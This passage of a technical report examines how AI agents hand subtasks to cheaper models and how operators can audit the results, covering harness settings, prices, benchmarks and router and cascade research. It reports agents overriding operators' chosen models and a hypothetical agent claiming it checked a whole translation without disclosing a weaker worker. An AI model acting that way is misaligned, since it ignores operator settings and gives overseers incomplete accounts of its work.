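# Auditing output quality when AI agents route subtasks to cheaper models

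## Background: agents, workers and the choice of model

An AI agent working on a large task can pass parts of it to other models, which are often cheaper and less capable than its own. The person who set the task usually gets back one finished product, such as a program, a research report or a translated document, and nothing in it shows which model produced which part. An auditor has to work out which model produced each part, then judge the quality of parts that may look equally polished whether a strong or a weak model wrote them.

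### Models, harnesses and workers

A language model takes in text and produces text. It keeps no memory between calls, and it cannot search the web or open a file itself, only write a request to do so. The harness is the software around the model that carries out these requests, feeds back the results, starts other models and keeps the logs. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) repeats the usual definition of an agent as a model plus a harness, though usage varies and some engineers use a separate term, scaffold, for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from. Claude Code, a programming product from the AI company Anthropic, is the harness for the model Claude. An agent works in a loop, which Anthropic's *Glossary* describes as gathering context, taking action, verifying the results and repeating until the task is done.

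The operator is the person or organisation that sets up the agent, pays for it and is responsible for its output. An operator can be a single developer or a company.

A harness can offer a tool that starts another agent. The model that uses this tool is the lead agent. It holds the whole task, decides what to hand off and writes the final result. The model it starts is a worker, or "subagent" in product documents, which does one subtask in its own context (the text a model has in front of it when it answers). The lead's written instructions to a worker are the brief. In *Partial Routing* (Arya and Jain, 2026), each brief stated the objective, the relevant files, the constraints and the acceptance criteria. The worker shared the lead's files and tools but started with a fresh context, and it returned a report when it finished or reached a cap on the number of model calls.

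Price is only one reason to delegate subtasks. A long search produces pages of results that the lead will never need again. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that in Claude Code, the worker keeps these results in its own context and returns only a summary. This is convenient for the lead but makes auditing harder, because the lead may write its final result from the summary without reading the work behind it.

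A weaker worker model does not necessarily make the result worse. In June 2025 Anthropic reported, as quoted by the developer Simon Willison, that a research system with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as workers beat Opus 4 working alone by 90.2% on an internal test. The two setups differed in the number of agents as well as the model, so the result cannot show how much stronger workers would have added.

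### Why prices differ so much

Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word, with one rate for the tokens a model reads and a higher one for the tokens it writes. Anthropic's *Pricing* gave these rates in November 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Output | What Anthropic recommends it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 8.00 | 40.00 | Demanding reasoning and long agentic work |
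| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | Long-running coding and knowledge work |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.00 | 10.00 | A balance of speed and intelligence |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.10 | 0.50 | High-volume classification, extraction and routing |

Fable costs eighty times as much as Haiku. Part of the gap arises because larger models generally do more computation for every token. Providers also set prices for commercial reasons, so the ratio does not measure the difference in ability. Haiku's price rises fivefold once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens, which reduces the ratio to sixteen. For text that the provider has already processed and stored, Fable costs $0.20 per million tokens and Haiku $0.01, a ratio of twenty.

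Two models' prices can differ much less per finished task than per token. Arya and Jain tested two OpenAI models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, whose token prices also differ twenty-fold, on a set of command-line tasks called Terminal-Bench 4.0. Working alone, Luna cost $0.39 per task compared with Sol's $1.17, only a threefold difference, presumably because Luna used many more tokens. Luna passed 8.7% of the tasks, while Sol passed 54.3%.

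The temptation to economise is stronger with agents than with chatbots, because every step of the loop resends the model its instructions, its tool descriptions and the history so far. Mane (2026), in *How to cut the cost of running AI agents*, cites a study in which an average agentic coding task used about 1,200 times the tokens of an average exchange in a chat about code. Most of those are input tokens, which cost less on a cheaper model. Model makers also encourage delegation, and Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* suggests that Fable or Opus plan the work and hand subtasks to Haiku. Delegating to a cheaper model is ordinary engineering, and an auditor who treats every instance as misconduct will waste a lot of time.

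### Who picks the model

Routing means choosing which model handles a request before any model has answered it. Three parties are in a position to do it.

The operator can choose a worker's model in the settings. For example, a Claude Code user can write a short definition file for a code-review worker, with one line naming Sonnet, and the worker will normally run on Sonnet. The harness maker's defaults also count as settings, because they are in place before the task begins and operators can usually change them if they know about them.

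The provider can route queries between models behind its interface. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, in most Claude applications, queries that trip Fable's cybersecurity safeguards go to the less capable Opus 4.8, and those that trip its biology safeguards go to Opus 5.

The lead agent can choose the worker's model during the task by naming it in the call that starts the worker. Only this is agent-initiated routing. Claude Code allows it, and the lead's choice overrides the model in the operator's definition file. As of May 2026, OpenAI's *Subagents* described something similar for the coding agent Codex. Codex started workers only at the operator's request, but if the operator pinned no model, Codex could choose a configuration that "balances intelligence, speed, and price". The wording doesn't specify whether the model or the harness around it makes the choice.

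Agents sometimes choose a different model from the one the operator set. Two complaints on the forum of Cursor, an AI code editor, describe agents choosing a more expensive one. In *Subagents are using Expensive Opus 4.78Max Fast*, from June 2026, an operator had selected Cursor's own Composer 2.5 Fast, but the lead agent started its review workers on Opus 4.8. This used up half of a subscription's usage allowance in a day. When asked why, the agent replied that it had wanted maximum depth of review. In *Wrong subagent model chosen automatically*, from the same summer, the operator had set Composer for searches, but a lead agent running on Grok 4.5 passed the name of GPT-5.6 Sol to two search workers. Replies in both threads confirmed that the lead agent had picked the model and called this a known issue.

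Both operators noticed because their usage jumped. An agent could use the same mechanism to choose a cheaper model, but that would lower the bill, and few people report a lower bill as a bug.

### What counts as an undisclosed downgrade

An undisclosed downgrade happens when a subtask is done by a weaker model than the operator asked for or would assume, and nobody tells the operator.

"Weaker" refers to the model's general standing, not its performance on the subtask in question, where it may do as well or better. When Arya and Jain had a language model grade the open models GLM 5.2 and MiniMax M3 on the parts of building a web application, the cheaper MiniMax matched GLM on page markup and scored slightly higher on configuring the environment, but scored about two points out of ten lower on server-side logic. Switching to a weaker model therefore counts as a downgrade even though it may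 not harm the result.

"Tells" has to mean that the operator gets the information in the ordinary course of things, whether before the work starts, on the screen while it runs, or with the result. Four cases show what does and doesn't count.

In July 2026, Willison (2026) told Claude Code to save money, instructing it to "use your judgement to decide an appropriate lower power model" for all coding tasks. The agent saved a note assigning substantial programming to Sonnet and trivial edits to Haiku. The main model would keep design, auditing and anything else that relied heavily on judgement, and would review the workers' output. This routing is agent-initiated and disclosed. If the agent had later sent an audit to Haiku without telling Willison, it would have gone beyond what he could expect from the note, and that subtask would count as undisclosed routing.

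A harness that sends searches to a small model by default is harder to classify. In October 2025 Catherine Wu, product manager of Claude Code, announced in a statement that Willison reproduced that the small Haiku 4.5 now powered Explore, the built-in worker that searches a codebase. The following April Mirin, in *36% of Your Claude Code Subagents Are Running on Haiku*, described setting Sonnet in every project and then learning from telemetry (detailed usage data) that Haiku had handled 36.5% of all calls, at a cost of $8 out of an estimated $354. The default appeared in the documentation but, by Mirin's account, not in the interface. An operator who had read Wu's announcement would have expected Haiku, but for one who had chosen Sonnet everywhere and relied on the interface, this was an undisclosed downgrade, even though the maker, not the agent, had chosen the model. Anthropic (2026) reported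 in its release notes for the week ending 3 July that Explore now inherits the session's model by default, with Opus as the ceiling. An operator who runs Fable on a Claude subscription therefore still gets Opus for searches, which is a much smaller step down.

An undisclosed downgrade occurs when an agent picks a small model without being asked to and the only trace is a line in a log. The operator could have found out by reading the log, but Mirin's telemetry recorded 7,222 model calls in 24 hours, and nobody reads that many without a specific reason. The log line is still useful because an auditor can find it.

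Finally, a provider might serve a different model from the one it names. If that model is weaker, the case technically meets the definition, and the operator is just as badly off. It has a separate name, model substitution, because the provider is at fault. The agent requested the right model, but the harness logged an incorrect name returned by the provider. An auditor can't detect this from records alone and has to test the model's behaviour. Anthropic's rerouting of flagged queries is not model substitution, because Anthropic announces it.

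### The auditor's questions, and an example

An audit of delegated work should establish which model did the work, whether the work was good enough, and whether anyone told the operator. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Mirin's telemetry showed which model had done the searching, but not whether the searches were any worse. Mirin inferred from the size of some Haiku calls that they involved real analysis, and after moving searches to Sonnet could say only that the results "feel more thorough". Willison had ordered the delegation and so knew about it, but also gave only an impression of its quality, writing that it seemed to be working well. Mane, who runs agents on models at three price levels, warns that quality can slip without any error message, and that the only symptom may be reviewers sending back more changes.

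In an invented example, a company that makes industrial pumps pays for a frontier agent to translate its product manual from English into German and check the translation. The manual has 1,000 segments, the units that translators' software works in, each usually a sentence, heading or table cell. The company, which is the operator here, has chosen Fable 5.2 in the settings and said nothing about workers. The lead agent translates and checks 800 segments itself. It judges the other 200 to be routine and hands them to a worker on Haiku 5.5. It then merges everything into one file and reports that it has translated and checked the manual, without mentioning Haiku. By the definition above, those 200 segments are an undisclosed downgrade.

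If each segment takes 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, including checking, it costs 6 cents on Fable and less than a tenth of a cent on Haiku at list prices. Running the whole manual on Fable would cost $60. Running a fifth of it on Haiku and the rest on Fable would cost $48.15, excluding the briefs and any discount for stored text. The company sees only the total cost and has no other figure to compare it with.

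The 200 segments may not all have been routine. Mane describes how a cheap model can end up with a judgement call by accident. A step such as "update the config to match" looks mechanical, but someone may have to decide which of two values the author intended, and the cheap model confidently picks one. In the pump manual, the equivalent could be a table cell that contains only the word "Close". German has different words for shutting a valve and being near it. A worker that isn't given the rest of the table has to guess, and the cell will contain a correctly spelled German word whether or not the guess is right.

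## How an agent hands a subtask to a cheaper model

The lead agent hands off a subtask with a single tool call. It writes a brief, may specify a model, and later receives a report. Suppose the pump company's translation agent runs in Claude Code, for which Anthropic documents each step.

### One hand-off, step by step

The lead agent starts with a list of worker types, each with a short description, and delegates a subtask when it matches one of them. For 200 routine segments, the most likely match is the built-in general-purpose worker. Operators can add their own worker types, and Anthropic advises those who want more delegation to include a phrase such as "use proactively" in the description. The operator can't see the decision to delegate until the worker starts.

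The lead then writes the brief. A new worker normally receives neither the operator's conversation with the lead nor the files the lead has already read. Besides the brief, it gets a system prompt (fixed instructions for its type), a snapshot of the project's version history and, in most cases, CLAUDE.md, the file where operators keep the project's standing instructions. If the pump company mentioned only in conversation that "Close" in the control tables always refers to valves, the lead has to repeat it in the brief. If the company wrote it in CLAUDE.md, a general-purpose worker gets it anyway, but the built-in search and planning workers, Explore and Plan, start without that file.

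The tool call contains the worker's type, a short label, the brief and, if the lead chooses one, a model. The operator's screen shows the call as one row with the type and label, such as "general-purpose(Translate routine segments)". To see the model, the operator has to type `/tasks`, which lists the workers and the model each is running on. A worker that finishes successfully drops off that list after 30 seconds, so an operator who steps away while the manual is being translated will probably miss which model it used.

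The worker usually runs in the background, but the operator can read its transcript as it works. Its permission requests appear in the main session under its name. Other differences are harder to notice. The size of the worker's context window depends on its own model and may be smaller than the lead's. The session's effort level, which controls how much reasoning a model does, doesn't carry over to a worker on a different model. A company that chose Fable at high effort could therefore have a subtask done by a smaller model that also reasons less.

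When the worker finishes, the lead receives only its final report. In *Delegent* (2026), a research system built on Claude Code, a frontier model briefs small models running on a local graphics processor and likewise receives only their final reports, not their tool outputs. In Claude Code, if a worker's model is unavailable and the operator has configured a fallback, the worker may switch models partway through. Its report then opens with a warning that names the new model, but the lead may not repeat that warning in the finished manual's cover note. Claude Code keeps each worker's full transcript in a separate file on the operator's disk, for 30 days by default.

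Part of the saving from a hand-off comes from giving the worker less context to reread, whichever model it runs on. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that rereading existing context made up as much as 73% of an agent's cost, even at the discounted price for stored text. One trivial search in a session of 100,000 tokens can cost as much as writing 1,000 new tokens. They also recalculated the cost of recorded sessions and found that giving each independent subtask only the history it needed would have saved 2% in the shortest sessions and 30% in the longest. An operator who objects to weaker workers can therefore still save some money by giving subtasks to fresh workers on the lead agent's own model.

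### What decides the worker's model

Several settings can name a worker's model, and they may disagree. Claude Code uses the first of these that is present:

1. the model that the lead names in the call;
2. the model in the worker's definition file, which the operator can write;
3. an environment variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL`;
4. the model of the conversation that started the worker.

The operator controls the second and third, and the lead can override both. The variable is weaker than its name suggests, since it also has no effect on Explore and Plan when set alone. Only an extension that the operator has installed ranks above the lead in this order, and it can replace the lead's choice with its own.

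An auditor can use this order to work out how a worker's model was chosen. The pump company set Fable for the session and nothing for workers, so a general-purpose worker should have inherited Fable. If it ran on Haiku and the company had no extensions, model restrictions or fallbacks, then either the lead must have asked for Haiku or another worker already running on Haiku must have started it.

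That second route exists because workers can start other workers, by default up to three layers below the main conversation. Each one inherits its model from the worker that started it, not from the session. In Anthropic's example, a lead on Opus starts a reviewer on Haiku. If the reviewer starts a search or general-purpose worker without naming a model, that worker also runs on Haiku. A single choice by the lead can therefore move a whole branch of the work to a cheaper model, while an operator in an interactive terminal gets back only the top worker's summary.

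The lead can't name an exact model version, only an alias such as `haiku` or `opus`, which normally points to a version that Anthropic selects. But if the alias belongs to the same family as the lead's own model, the worker gets the lead's version. For example, a lead on Opus 4.7 that asks for `opus` gets Opus 4.7, not a newer version. An auditor can therefore learn only the model family from an alias in the call, and needs the worker's own record to establish the version.

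Companies can also restrict their staff to an allowlist of models. If the model requested for a worker isn't on the list, Claude Code first tries the newest permitted version in the same family, on providers that support this. It then tries the model in the environment variable, and finally the parent's model. The replacement can be stronger or weaker than the model requested. If a company blocks Haiku, a worker meant for Haiku may run on Fable at eighty times the price. A reviewer deliberately assigned to Opus may run on the lead's Sonnet if Opus is blocked. Claude Code shows a warning with the names of both models, but Anthropic describes this only for workers directly below the main conversation in an interactive session. Operators shouldn't count on a warning when the agent runs unattended overnight or when a worker starts another worker.

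An operator who wants certainty can set a second variable, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBAGENT_MODEL_FORCE`, to 1. Claude Code then ignores the definition files, the lead can no longer pass a model, and every worker runs on the model in the first variable, with two exceptions. A fork, which is a worker that inherits the whole conversation, keeps its parent's model. So does a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs in a worker and is set to inherit. With both variables set, the pump company could have kept all 1,000 segments on Fable for $11.85 more.

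Forcing the use of one model rules out cheap workers even for jobs they would do well. An operator can instead block particular worker types or the whole delegation tool. To use any of these controls, the operator has to know that the lead can choose a model.

### How the Explore default changed

Defaults also change, so an operator who never touches a setting can get different models from one month to the next. Explore ran on Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, but by July 2026 it inherited the main conversation's model, according to Anthropic's documentation.

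In November 2026 Anthropic still described inheritance as the rule, but when the lead model was Fable, the model Explore used depended on how the operator bought access. Explore ran on Opus for operators with a Claude subscription or an account on Anthropic's developer console. It stayed on Fable for those using Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry, which resell Anthropic's models. Two companies with identical settings could therefore have their searches run by different models if they bought access from different suppliers.

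An operator who preferred the old arrangement can restore it by defining a worker named Explore with Haiku as its model, which replaces the built-in definition. An auditor looking at an old session needs the date, the software version and the supplier as well as the settings. Otherwise, the auditor will mistake a search by Haiku in late 2025 for the lead's decision, when it was the product's default behavior.

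### Other harnesses

OpenAI's coding agent Codex reverses the first two steps in Claude Code's order. As of September 2026, according to OpenAI, Codex first uses the model in a worker's definition file, then the one named when the worker starts, then a general default for workers, and finally the parent's model. An operator who pins a model in the file therefore keeps it even if the lead names another. Codex delegates only when the operator, or a project or skill instruction, calls for it. In ChatGPT Work, a related product, the highest intelligence setting, Ultra, lets the model delegate without a request.

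Codex also changed within the year. According to its documentation in May, Codex could still choose a worker's model if the operator hadn't pinned one. Then a user complained, in *Codex cli can no longer spawn subagents with specific models or reasoning*, that workers had inherited the parent's model since the release of GPT-5.6, which made it impossible to plan with a strong model and implement with a cheap one. So some operators want the downgrade. In OpenAI's programming interface, as OpenAI described it in July, the question doesn't arise because all workers use the model of the original request.

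Cursor gives the lead the most freedom. Two users complained about expensive workers they hadn't chosen (devjunaid, *Sub agents triggers even when disabled and uses Opus for no reason*; omerferhatt, *The subagents use much pricey models despite they're not active or selected*). Cursor told both that workers don't automatically inherit the chat's model and that "by design" the agent picks whichever model it judges best for each subtask. It pointed them to a setting that controls the model for Explore workers but not for any other type.

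Even that setting isn't available to everyone. According to a reply in *Cursor subagent default model*, the built-in workers on free and older plans run Cursor's own model, Composer, unless the user switches on a more expensive mode in which workers inherit the parent's model.

OpenRouter, which sells access to many providers' models through one interface, divides the decision differently. In its tool, which Rogers announced in *Subagent*, the operator chooses the worker's model in advance and the lead decides only when to use it. The worker sees only the task description, can't start workers of its own, and can be called at most ten times per request. Both models appear on the operator's activity page. The operator therefore knows which models are in use, but the lead still decides which subtasks go to the weaker one. The pump company would know from the activity page that it had paid for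 some Haiku, but would still have to find out which segments Haiku had translated.

### How one sentence becomes a routing policy

An operator can also deliberately let the lead agent choose the model, as Willison did in July 2026, a few days before Fable's price was due to rise. The agent turned Willison's one-sentence instruction for saving money into a memory file called `delegate-coding-to-subagents`, which contains much more than the original instruction.

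Besides dividing the work between Sonnet, Haiku and the main model, the file quotes the instruction with its date and gives the reason that "implementation work rarely needs the top-tier model". It also requires the lead to give each worker a self-contained brief and to review the result before it is committed to the project. Willison had asked for none of these details. The agent devised the two-tier policy, including its exemptions and quality check, and stored it where it could apply to later work on the same project.

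These rules are sensible, and the file discloses more than most operators get. An auditor can also use it to check, for example, whether Haiku received any work that a programmer would call substantive and whether the lead reviewed each result. But the lead decides each time whether an edit is trivial or substantive. The policy also works through the model parameter, so it overrides any model the operator has set in a worker's definition file. Workers don't load the lead's memory, so a Haiku worker that starts another worker won't have the rule about keeping judgement-heavy tasks on the main model unless the lead put it in the brief.

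### How often agents delegate, and how well they choose

Models differ enormously in how much they delegate. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, tested models on 160 bookkeeping tasks, using one harness without workers and another that let the lead start them. Eight models ran in both:

| Lead model | Runs in which it started workers | Workers per task | Change in score with the worker harness (points) |
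|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 | −0.8 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 | +0.5, +2.4, +7.5 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 | +0.5, −2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 | +1.3, +0.9 |

The score is the average share of grading criteria that a model's answers met. Only Grok's gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and Grok was not the heaviest delegator. Benchek and colleagues concluded that heavy delegation reflects a model's preference more than any gain in performance.

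That seems a fair reading of the table, but the second harness also differed in other ways, such as checking the arguments of tool calls and blocking repeated calls, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of delegation. The rates also include workers of any kind, so they don't show how often a lead picked a cheaper model. An auditor can use them mainly as a starting expectation. Nearly every long job run by Fable 5 probably involved workers, while most of those run by Gemini 3.1 Pro probably didn't.

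Starting a worker is often unnecessary. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) marks which workers a sensible lead would start, and when, for each of 166 office tasks. In 77 of them, the lead would start none because it could do the task efficiently alone. The overall index multiplies two scores. The first measures how closely the lead's workers matched the marked plan, and the second compares the result with working alone on success, speed and cost, where 50% means no difference. The best model, GLM-5.3, had an overall index of 24.6%. If its results with delegation were about the same as working alone, its score for matching the plan was only about 50%.

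There has been less research on how to choose a model for each worker. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as team leads on 400 problems, ranging from mathematics to tracing the cause of software failures. The lead couldn't use tools or answer by itself. It had to create workers and pick a model for each from a pool of six, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The pool came with a short description of each model, based on public information.

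A language model then graded how well the lead had delegated, marking it down for faults such as choosing a worker's model without considering the subtask. Leads had the most trouble delegating when they needed workers with different roles, as in failure tracing or a treasure-hunt game with separate scouts and carriers. The grades correlated fairly well with a human annotator's (0.77), but each combined the choice of model with the quality of the roles and briefs, so we can't tell from them how often the choice of model itself was wrong.

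Another experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of model choice. Gao and colleagues gave GPT-5.4, the strongest lead, three kinds of notes from earlier runs: general workflows, practical tricks, and "model cards" recording how each worker model had performed on particular tasks. Removing the model cards lowered the average score on four tasks by 2.49 points, compared with 1.75 for the tricks and 1.22 for the workflows. Without the model cards, the failure-tracing score fell from 16.42 to 12.55. Repeated runs with other models varied by about a point, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Still, it makes sense that a lead would choose workers better with a record of their past performance than with public descriptions alone.

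Agents in ordinary use rarely have such a record. Arya and Jain write that standard worker tools leave the lead to its own judgement, with "no measured outcomes and little user control". When the pump company's lead called 200 segments routine, for example, it had a general idea of what Haiku could do but no evidence of how Haiku handles German table cells.

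## How routers and cascades decide that a cheap model will do

Researchers studied how to choose between a cheap and an expensive language model before agents began making that choice. They have mostly used two designs, routers and cascades, and have measured how often each goes wrong, so these designs are a useful standard for judging a lead agent that delegates by guesswork.

A router chooses before any model has answered:

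1. Read the request.
2. For each available model, predict how good its answer would be and what it would cost.
3. Send the request to the model with the best balance of the two, and return whatever it writes.

A cascade lets the cheap model try first:

1. Get an answer from the cheap model.
2. Have a scorer read the request and the answer, and rate the answer.
3. If the score reaches a threshold, return the cheap answer. Otherwise escalate, which means passing the request to a stronger model.

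A router requires paying for only one answer per request, but it doesn't check whether the cheap model's answer is good. A cascade can catch a bad answer, although the cheap attempt still costs money when it is discarded. For the table cell "Close" in the pump manual, a router would have to predict whether Haiku could translate it correctly. A cascade would score Haiku's German translation, which helps only if the scorer can detect a wrong word.

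### Three early systems

In *FrugalGPT*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) built a cascade of three models and tested it on identifying what financial headlines reported about the price of gold. The cheap GPT-J answered first, followed if necessary by J1-Large and then GPT-4. To score the answers, they trained DistilBERT, a language model much smaller than any of the three, on labelled examples to predict whether an answer was right. The cascade accepted GPT-J's answer if it scored above 0.96 and J1-Large's if it scored above 0.37. They chose these thresholds by searching for the highest accuracy within a budget, so the thresholds do not indicate how often the accepted answers are right.

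On the headlines, the cascade cost 80% less than GPT-4 and was 1.5% more accurate. It could beat GPT-4 because the cheaper models were sometimes right where GPT-4 was wrong. Across three datasets, it matched the accuracy of the best single model for 59% to 98% less money. Chen and colleagues point out that the cascade requires labelled examples that resemble the live requests. The pump company would need a set of its own table cells with translations already marked right or wrong.

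*AutoMix* (Aggarwal, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) uses no trained scorer. A small model answers a question about a passage, then checks whether the passage supports the answer. It repeats the check several times with some randomness, and the share of "correct" verdicts becomes its confidence. In one example, the small model answered that the Chinese emperor Shen Nong drank tea in 1990, then rejected that answer when it checked the passage, which gives a date of about 2737 BC.

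Such self-checks are noisy, so Aggarwal and colleagues added a second layer that learns from as few as 50 labelled examples how much to trust each confidence value. It can also avoid sending a request to the large model when no model is likely to solve it. The system cut costs by more than half with comparable performance. But the self-check works because the model has a passage to check its answer against. A Haiku worker given one table cell without the rest of the table could check its guess only against the word in that cell, "Close".

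*RouteLLM* (2024) describes a router that chooses between one strong and one weak model by estimating the probability that the strong model's answer would beat the weak model's in a comparison. According to *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025), the router was trained on 80,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers, and 120,000 synthetic examples. Moslem and Kelleher (2026) report in their survey, *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, that the best version had to send only 13.4% of requests to GPT-4 to close half the quality gap between GPT-4 and the weaker Mixtral, while choosing at random would have required 49%.

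### What a cascade costs and how often it is right

Let c be the cost of a cheap answer, C the cost of a strong one, and e the escalation rate, the share of requests that go on to the strong model. Every request pays for the cheap attempt, and the escalated ones pay for the strong model too:

expected cost = c + eC

If a is the accuracy of the accepted answers and s is the strong model's accuracy on the escalated requests, then:

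expected quality = (1 − e) × a + e × s

Suppose the strong model costs C per request and the cheap model costs a tenth as much. The cascade escalates 30% of requests, 96% of the answers it accepts from the cheap model are right, and the strong model gets 90% of the escalated requests right. The average cost per request is then 0.1C + 0.3C = 0.4C, and the share of correct answers is 0.7 × 0.96 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 94.2%. The strong model's 90% is lower than the cheap model's 96% because the cascade sends the strong model the harder requests.

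The scorer adds to this cost. Excluding the scorer, this cascade saves money as long as it escalates fewer than 90% of requests. A router that sent the same 30% straight to the strong model would cost slightly less, 0.37C, because it wouldn't try the cheap model on those requests first.

Any loss of quality comes from the accepted answers, since the strong model handles the escalated requests either way. If the strong model would have got 97% of the accepted requests right, the cascade loses 0.7 percentage points of accuracy in return for a 60% saving. Many operators would accept that trade.

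With Haiku and Fable, c is an eightieth of C. Running all 1,000 segments of the pump manual through a cascade with a 30% escalation rate would cost $18.75 instead of $60, and $18 of that would go on escalations. Escalating less is therefore the only way to save much more, so anyone under pressure to cut costs has a reason to loosen the threshold.

### Why the scorer matters most

A false acceptance happens when a cascade accepts a wrong answer from the cheap model. In the example, 4% of the accepted answers are wrong, which is 2.8% of all requests, or 28 segments of the manual. Nothing flags these errors, and each one lowers the bill because the cascade doesn't call the more expensive model.

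The opposite mistake is to escalate a good answer, which only wastes money. Chen and colleagues show a case in which all three models gave the same answer, but the operator paid for all three because the scorer rated the first two answers too low to accept. An operator can at least see this waste in the bill.

A cascade's quality depends heavily on its scorer. Suppose the cheap model is right on 80% of all requests and the strong model on 95%, which fits the figures above. If the scorer instead escalated 30% of requests at random, quality would fall to 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.95, or 84.5%, while the cost would stay at 0.4C. An operator watching only the bill and the escalation rate could not tell this cascade from the original, which is right on 94.2% of requests.

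False acceptance rates need a stated denominator. With the good scorer, 4% of accepted answers are wrong, but the scorer accepts 14% of the cheap model's wrong answers (2.8 out of every 20). Both figures are fair, and a vendor will presumably quote the lower one.

A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of right answers, so that answers scored at 0.9 are right 90% of the time. With a calibrated score, the operator can choose a threshold by deciding how much error to tolerate. A cascade can work without calibration if right answers generally score higher than wrong ones, but the operator then has to find the threshold by testing different values on labelled examples.

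Moving the threshold from "accept everything" to "escalate everything" traces a curve of quality against cost. Assigning requests at random gives roughly a straight line between the cheap model's result and the strong model's. A scorer is worth using only if its curve lies above that line. The first requests moved to the cheap model tend to reduce quality the least. Moslem and Kelleher report that when the router HybridLLM chose between Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-turbo, sending 20% of requests to the smaller model reduced the quality score by at most 1%, while sending 40% reduced it by about 4%.

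### Routing and cascading as one problem

Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Routing and Cascading for LLMs*, showed that both designs solve the same problem with different information. The best router picks the model with the highest value of

estimated quality − λ × estimated cost

where λ sets how much quality the operator will give up to save money. A tighter budget means a larger λ. A cascade makes the same choice again after each answer, using what it has learned from that answer.

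In an example close to theirs, the cheap model costs 0.5 and the strong one costs 1, so continuing to the strong model brings the total to 1.5. After reading the cheap answer, the cascade estimates its quality at 0.3 and expects 0.6 from the strong model. If λ is 0.1, stopping is worth 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25 and continuing is worth 0.6 − 0.15 = 0.45, so the cascade continues. If λ is 1, stopping is worth −0.2 and continuing is worth −0.9, so the cascade returns the cheap answer. A poor answer can therefore get through because the scorer rated it too high, or because the budget was too tight to continue despite a low score. An auditor who finds a bad answer should also check its score to see which happened, since improving the scorer won't help if the budget is too tight.

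Most cascades only compare the latest score with a fixed threshold, without estimating whether a stronger model would do better. Dekoninck and colleagues added that estimate. They also proposed cascade routing, which can start with any model, skip some, and return to a cheaper one if a more expensive model gives a bad answer.

They tested the methods on RouterBench, a collection of stored answers from eleven models, adding artificial noise to the estimates of quality and cost. Each method received a score for the area under its cost-quality curve, where higher is better:

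| Method, with eleven models | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing models without looking at the request | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Routing | 83.3 | 72.5 |
| Cascade with fixed thresholds | 84.3 | 69.7 |
| Cascade routing | 87.3 | 74.2 |

With poor estimates, the ordinary cascade did worse than not judging the answers at all. Cascade routing held up best, but it also lost most of its advantage.

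A perfect scorer doesn't guarantee success either. On SWE-Bench, a set of real software problems, Dekoninck and colleagues let the cascade check each answer with the tests that define a correct solution. The threshold cascade with ten models scored 38.5, compared with 40.5 for blind mixing and 53.2 for their own cascade. Because each answer either passed or failed, the threshold cascade could only accept everything or accept only correct solutions. The second policy presumably wastes a lot of money on problems that no model can solve.

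On SWE-Bench, routing did no better than blind mixing because the problem description gave the router too little information. Routing did much better on a mixture of mathematics and programming questions, where the router knew which benchmark each question came from and had specialist models for both subjects. It scored 58.2 there, compared with 47.0 for the threshold cascade. The pump manual looks more like SWE-Bench, because the word "Close" gives no indication of how hard the cell is to translate.

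### How confidence scores and routers fail

The easiest way to get a score is to ask the model how sure it is. Moslem and Kelleher describe a comparison of eight ways to measure a small model's confidence, in which the models' own stated confidence tracked correctness poorly. Classifiers trained to predict correctness did better, as did measures of how much probability the model assigned to its own text. On the 20% of requests where the small models were most confident, they matched the large ones. But a lead agent normally has no access to a worker's internals, so any measure of confidence it gets is likely to be a statement in the worker's report, which is the least reliable kind.

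Even scores based on a model's internal probabilities can be too weak for a cascade to beat blind mixing. When Dekoninck and colleagues used them on multiple-choice questions, a threshold cascade of three Gemma models scored 54.3, compared with 61.7 for blind mixing. A cascade of three Llama models beat blind mixing by half a point.

Routers can fail badly when the type of work changes. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Router*, trained several small routers on single-turn coding tasks, such as writing a function or a test. On new tasks of the same sort, four of them came within about 1.3 points of a lookup table listing the best model for each category. The same four then routed agentic programming tasks, which involve planning, moving between files and repeated debugging. Their picks solved between 9% and 21% of these tasks, while randomly picked models solved 31% and Claude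 Opus 4.6 alone solved 57%. Testing these routers only on familiar types of task would not have revealed the problem.

Some routers respond to the subject of a request more than to its difficulty. Moslem and Kelleher report that the tests in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* showed routers sending attempts to bypass a model's safety training to weaker, less safe models, and simple questions to the strongest model. Other routers pick the most expensive model more and more often as the budget grows, even when a cheaper one would do, because tiny errors in the predicted scores decide near-ties. The operator can at least see this overuse in the bill.

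Moslem and Kelleher also found that most methods combine errors and cost in a single number, which hides the difference between an expensive right answer and a cheap wrong one. Studies that use the same benchmark rarely use the same models, metric or measure of cost, so their results can't be combined into a ranking. No method in the survey both evaluates answers and keeps learning after deployment, because the cascades evaluate answers but stay fixed and the routers that adapt use only the requests.

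### When the lead agent decides for itself

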